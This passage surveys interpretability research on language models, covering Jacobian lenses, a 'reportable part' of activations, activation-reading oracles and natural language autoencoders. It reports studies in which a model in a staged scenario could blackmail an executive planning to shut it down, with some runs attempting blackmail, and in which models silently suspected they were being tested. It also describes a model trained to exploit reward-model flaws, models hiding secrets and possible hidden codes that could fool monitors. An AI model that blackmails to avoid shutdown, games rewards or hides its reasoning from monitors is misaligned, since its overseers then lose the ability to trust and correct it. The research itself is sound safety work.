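They used 1,000 prompts. To read an activation vector h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, with W as the matrix that scores the tokens:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

Here "norm" is the model's standard rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

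The lens averages a direction's effect across contexts. If a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, its average effect is zero and the lens doesn't pick it up. A direction that modestly raises the score in almost every context shows up clearly. The lens therefore detects a general tendency to produce a word, even though the model may never produce it in the text at hand.

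An older tool, the logit lens, skips J and applies the last step directly to the middle layers. It works well near the output but gives mostly noise in earlier layers. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from each layer, and it tends to show the answer without the intermediate steps. On a question that required identifying Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from about 38% of the way through the model, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

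### The reportable part of a concept

The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these directions could produce any activation vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of vectors these combinations can produce the J-space. Any activation vector then splits into a reportable part, which is its closest match in the J-space, and a remainder.

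For concept vectors made in the same way as Lindsey's, the reportable part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of a vector's variance when the split used up to 16 lens directions.

To compare the two parts, the researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another, for instance soccer with rugby. Swapping the reportable parts put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. The 5% fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, so that the concept couldn't re-enter the reportable part by another route. Swapping lens directions alone, without concept vectors, succeeded in 88% of trials.

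The contrast between 59% and 5% is less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. First, the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, so they would be expected to have some special influence on reports. Second, the researchers scaled both parts to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so equal scaling enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the rest. The experiment therefore shows that the reportable part has much more influence for its size, but not how the two parts compare at their natural strengths.

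The same split helps explain concept injection. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version in which the reply already opened with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name it. With no injection, its top answer was "elephant", and the lens showed "elephant" while the model was still reading the question. When they injected the lens direction for another word, such as "lightning", the model named that word in most trials. Injecting only the reportable part of a concept vector worked nearly as well, while injecting the rest produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. This partly replicates Lindsey's result on a newer model, but the test was easier because the model didn't have to judge whether there had been an injection. The study also came from the same company, and Lindsey was one of its authors.

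### Intermediate steps in reasoning

More surprisingly, the model also uses the reportable part when it isn't reporting on anything. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider and then give its number of legs, 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the lens direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

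Over 50 questions of this type, with randomly chosen replacements, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model seems to identify the animal before the answer, because swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This gap is evidence that the swap doesn't work simply because the "ant" direction contains some "6".

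The researchers also checked this without using the lens to find the concept. They built a probe direction for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split it, as before, into a reportable part and the rest. Swapping the reportable part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. When they held the lens directions fixed, swapping the rest changed the answer in 6% of trials. This is the study's best evidence that the reportable part helps produce the answer rather than only reflecting a computation done elsewhere, because the probe came from activations as the model processed the concept, not from the concept's effect on the model's words.

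A model can use one concept for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent together. Of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 produced the right new answer, including 42 of the 48 country swaps but none of the number swaps. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the reportable part, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

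Gurnee and colleagues then suppressed the reportable part as a whole. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active lens directions, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), finding answers in a passage, or judging sentiment and grammaticality. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

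The results only roughly fit the researchers' description of a divide between flexible reasoning and routine processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the reportable part, yet scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, were among those that dropped sharply. In the tasks that held up, the model could pick its answer from a passage, a list or a few labels, while in most of the tasks that suffered, it had to come up with the answer itself. This difference can't fully explain the results either, because the suppressed model still predicted most words of ordinary text normally. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict in advance whether a new task will need the reportable part.

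### Properties a model uses without naming them

The most important case for self-report concerns verb tense. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be in the past tense and asked it to predict that word. It predicted a past-tense word, so it had taken the tense into account, but "past" did not appear among the top words of the lens anywhere in the passage. When they gave the model the same passage and asked when the events took place, "past" did appear. The question alone had therefore brought the label into the reportable part.

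To test whether the tense was represented elsewhere or the lens had just failed to detect it, the researchers trained a linear probe for tense in a separate experiment and removed the probe's reportable part. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's reading by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When the researchers told the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens's ranking, while the probe's reading stayed close to its baseline. What the model represents about a sentence can therefore change independently of what it is ready to say about it.

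The evidence that the model used the tense comes from its correct prediction, not from an edit, but a similar experiment on line length did include one. To continue text with line breaks at a regular width, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line so that it knows when to break it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued such text, no numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers replaced every lens direction for a number in the forties with one for a number in the sixties, and the line breaks didn't move. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the edit changed the answer from F to S.

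A model may perform a task without using a concept that the lens can read. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens regardless of the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Lepori and colleagues found the same gap between what can be read and what the model can use in their work with grids of words, except that here the model is evidently using some other representation of the same fact.

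Even a perfectly accurate self-report would therefore cover only a fraction of what a model represents and uses. In the study, the reportable part accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations at any layer. At most about 15% of the features that a sparse autoencoder found lay mainly along a few lens directions without simply promoting the next word. Many of the others tracked things like the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range.

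A concept can be fully reportable even when only a small part of its vector is, so the 7% and 15% figures don't measure how much of its knowledge a model can report. The line-length experiment also shows that information can become reportable when someone asks for it, which means an answer may report a state that the question created. If a model continues a story and someone then asks which tense it used, a correct answer describes the story but doesn't show that the label "past" had any role in the earlier processing.

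### Reportable but unreported

A state in the reportable part can still go unreported. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had rejected. Right after that choice, the word "BUT" appeared much more strongly in the lens than when the reply picked the preferred option. In 88% of cases the model still argued for the option it had been given, and it almost never reversed the choice.

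In other cases the internal state and the text agree. The researchers gave the same model a staged scenario in which an email assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, and in 71% of runs the model's written reasoning also said the situation was a test. Removing the lens directions for such words cut that share to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The written statement was a fair guide to something that affected the model's behaviour, but nobody could have known that from the statement alone.

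### How far the lens can be trusted

The estimate of what a model can report depends on the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues list several of the lens's limitations. It has directions only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. It produces a list of words without the relations between them, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together with no indication of which is a property of which. Some lists make no sense to a human reader, and nearly all lists from the first third of the model are noise, which could be a fact about the model or a fault in the lens.

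Extending the vocabulary recovers more. The researchers built directions for longer words by averaging activations from text just before those words appeared. When they replaced the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". The figure of 6% to 7% therefore probably underestimates how much a model could put into words. Methods that describe activations in whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, can express relations that a list of words can't, but their descriptions are more likely to include fabricated details.

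Anthropic also invited outside researchers to comment. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning in a way that others aren't. They are less sure that these representations form a single system. Different mechanisms might make different representations available, and the lens would still group them together because they all promote words. In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of the findings on a model with downloadable weights.

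Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the results with a theory of the brain that they helped to develop. In that theory, specialised processes run in parallel, and a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that all of them can access. They think the reportable part of the model's internal state closely resembles this workspace in its limited capacity, its wide influence on later processing, and its greater role in deliberate reasoning than in routine tasks.

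The paper also describes differences between the model and the brain. A brain can keep a state going through loops of activity, whereas a transformer passes each token through its layers once. Around 25 lens directions are active at a time, while human working memory is usually said to hold three or four items. But many of those 25 are near-synonyms. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer.

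Another difference is in how information enters the workspace. In the brain, a faint stimulus either enters or doesn't, and Dehaene and Naccache at first found no evidence of this in the model. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed. From a little over a third of the way through the layers, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache still don't think it has been fully demonstrated that the model has this all-or-none entry. If it does, a report drawn from the later layers would name one country and omit the ambiguity represented in the early layers.

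People misdescribe their own processing too. In experiments on choice blindness, which Dehaene and Naccache cite, participants explain a choice they didn't make. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that the model's wrong account of addition is a similar failure, in which the method stays outside the part it can report, but they say the evidence is still thin. One lens result fits their suggestion. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top of the lens one after another. The model could in principle report those intermediate results correctly and still give a false account of how it added 4 and 17. A direct test would be to look for the rough size and the last digit in the lens during a sum like 36 + 59, and to see whether swapping them there changes the answer, the explanation or neither.

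## Translating activations into text with a second model

Claude 3.5 Haiku was wrong when it said it carried the one, and its training had never compared such accounts with its activations. Researchers can include that comparison in training by using a second network, the reader, to turn the activations of the first model, the target, into text. The target stays fixed during this training.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for using a second model as a reader instead of asking the target directly. A follow-up question lets the target go back over the whole conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't drawn while answering, whereas a reader that receives a single activation has much less information. The target might also answer dishonestly, while training rewards the reader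 for text that fits the activation.

Neither reason guarantees that the text is accurate. A reader is also a language model, often a copy of the target, and it can make things up. The reporter in the diamond vault example posed the same problem.

### Readers that answer questions

The simplest readers need no extra training. Researchers insert an activation into a language model's prompt and let the model complete the text. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers to answer questions instead. The researcher writes a question next to a placeholder token, then adds the target's activation v to the reader's own activation h at that token, after scaling v to the same length as h:

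h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The reader was trained on about a million examples of three tasks. It answered questions about the target's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review was positive), and predicted the words just before or after the passage the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the readers on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The reader was trained only on activations from the original model, which didn't have the secrets, so it most likely got them from the fine-tuned models' activations. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, a method that only prompted the model did better.

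Most tests are harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a reader can score well by reconstructing the target's input text from the activations and answering from that. Its answers would then describe the input text, which anyone could read directly.

### The reader's knowledge and the target's

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a common benchmark can't detect this problem. In a typical question, the target processes text about a country and the reader has to name that country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and reader, a trained reader averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given only the text. With Ministral-8B, the average was higher with only the text (68%) than with the trained reader (61%).

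The researchers then fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people, so that the reader couldn't have learned the answers beforehand. The reader identified the right country 72% of the time when a person's country fitted their name, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the countries among the names. When the names and attributes were made up, the reader scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

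The reverse experiment is even more worrying. Li and colleagues trained the reader, but not the target, on the made-up facts. The reader should have scored zero if it relied only on the target's activations, but it gave the right answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Presumably the activations conveyed the person's name and the reader supplied the rest from its own training.

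These readers had narrower training than the activation oracles, which did recover facts that only the target had learned. So readers can draw on the target's activations. But a correct answer is good evidence that a reader did so only if it couldn't have got the answer from the input or its own knowledge.

### From activation to paragraph and back

Question-answering readers also need training examples whose answers researchers already know, and the question itself can suggest an answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026 and Slava Chalnev developed independently, avoid both problems.

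This method uses two modified copies of the target model. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h replaces one token's vector, and it writes a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* contains only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It receives the paragraphs, but not h, and outputs an estimate of h. The method scales every activation to length one and scores the estimate in the same way as a probe's R².

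An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a late layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the descriptions. After the warm start, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

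The next stage was reinforcement learning. The verbalizer wrote several descriptions of each activation, and training made it more likely to write the ones that let the reconstructor get closest to h. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions, and a penalty kept the verbalizer's writing close to that of the warm start. The finished autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up.

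### What the descriptions get right

The researchers tested autoencoders for three Claude models on five tasks where they could work out in advance what an activation should contain. The descriptions generally became more informative during training, though some gains were small. On one classification task, the Opus 4.6 version improved only from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tasks don't separate what the target model represents from what is in its input.

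The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage didn't mention. In the Opus 4.6 version, about 64% of claims about a text's general theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Training did not noticeably reduce the rate of false claims.

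Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They also found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. All these error rates concern claims about the input text, which researchers can look up, unlike the model's reasoning.

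### Suspecting a test without mentioning it

The best-known finding with these autoencoders comes from a simulated safety test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer and chose not to. The model never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an autoencoder's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this more widely by sampling 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses. A grader read the descriptions of the activations at those tokens and flagged the response if at least one showed signs that the model recognised an evaluation. The grader flagged 16% of responses on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a standard coding benchmark), and less than 1% in ordinary conversations.

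Nobody can directly observe whether the model suspects a test, so the researchers changed things that should affect its suspicion. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measured rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same in every one. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

Rewriting the prompt is the weaker check, because a verbalizer that only described how artificial the text looked would also pass. Editing the activations leaves the prompt unchanged, but it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect the edited direction. Two of 50 real coding sessions were also flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A description can therefore reflect the topic of a text rather than the model's view of its own situation.

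The rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects anything. On the blackmail test, mentions of a test were more common in the model's written reasoning than in the descriptions, apparently because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant passage.

Autoencoders also helped in an auditing exercise. Anthropic had used fabricated research to teach a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 about supposed flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and had then trained it to exploit those flaws. An AI agent investigated the model without access to its training data. It identified the motive to exploit reward models 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one.

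But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its own weights contained the fabricated research. This makes it much harder to tell what a particular activation represented, though it hardly matters to an auditor, because the information came from the investigated model either way. The activations probably contributed, because the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, even though they had the same starting weights.

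### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

Other researchers tested how much the final text depends on the descriptions used in the warm start. They trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only those descriptions, which Claude wrote.

Reinforcement learning undid some changes to the descriptions. When every description ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, training removed the sentence within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A sentence that never varies takes up space without giving the reconstructor any information about the activation.

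In the main experiment, Claude wrote deliberately false statements about each text. Afterwards, a newer Claude model judged whether the verbalizer's statements were plausible, meaning true of the text that the target was processing:

| Warm start | Score after warm start | Final score | Plausible after warm start | Plausible at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
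| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's statements less plausible while improving its score.

A false description may still lead back to the right activation because a few true details in it supply most of the information needed. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of ordinary descriptions, which is about the last word, scored 0.67.

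The falsehoods may instead vary systematically with the text. For example, a verbalizer might write "a bread recipe" whenever the text is about dogs and "a soup recipe" whenever it is about cats. The reconstructor can learn this pairing and recover the right activation every time, even though none of the texts contains a recipe.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so a code in the exact wording or order is unlikely. These tests wouldn't expose the recipe code, in which a bread recipe stands for dogs, because a paraphrase such as "instructions for baking a loaf" would still point to dogs.

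Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that text can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what it does. Chalnev's results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fit this. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but he took this mainly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked. Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

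The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's descriptions contained a much larger share of accurate claims than the Qwen autoencoder's, so the Qwen experiment doesn't establish that Anthropic's descriptions are equally unreliable. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder also had the lower reconstruction score, 0.61, which is another reason not to use that score to judge whether descriptions are true.

Some researchers are therefore looking for other measures. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately and compares the usual reconstructor with one trained independently, which wouldn't have learned a private code. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring explanations for usefulness, false claims and writing quality.

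### Editing the description

The best answer to the worry about codes comes from editing the verbalizer's text and testing whether the target model's output changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The verbalizer's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the target's activations. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and it might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

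A second experiment avoids that objection. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and converted the change into an edit as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random edits.

If "reward" had been an arbitrary code, "penalty" probably wouldn't have had the effect its ordinary meaning suggests. This is good evidence for one claim in the description, although the model's behaviour in this set-up was sensitive to small changes and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A successful edit doesn't show that the rest of the description is accurate. The rabbit description, for example, included a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in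 the prompt.

### Translation in practice

Both these checks and generating the text take time. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mostly use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then test by other methods. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired translated English prompts with replies left in the original language.

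Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become a poorer guide to problems. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while methods for translating activations into text have improved enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs on deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.
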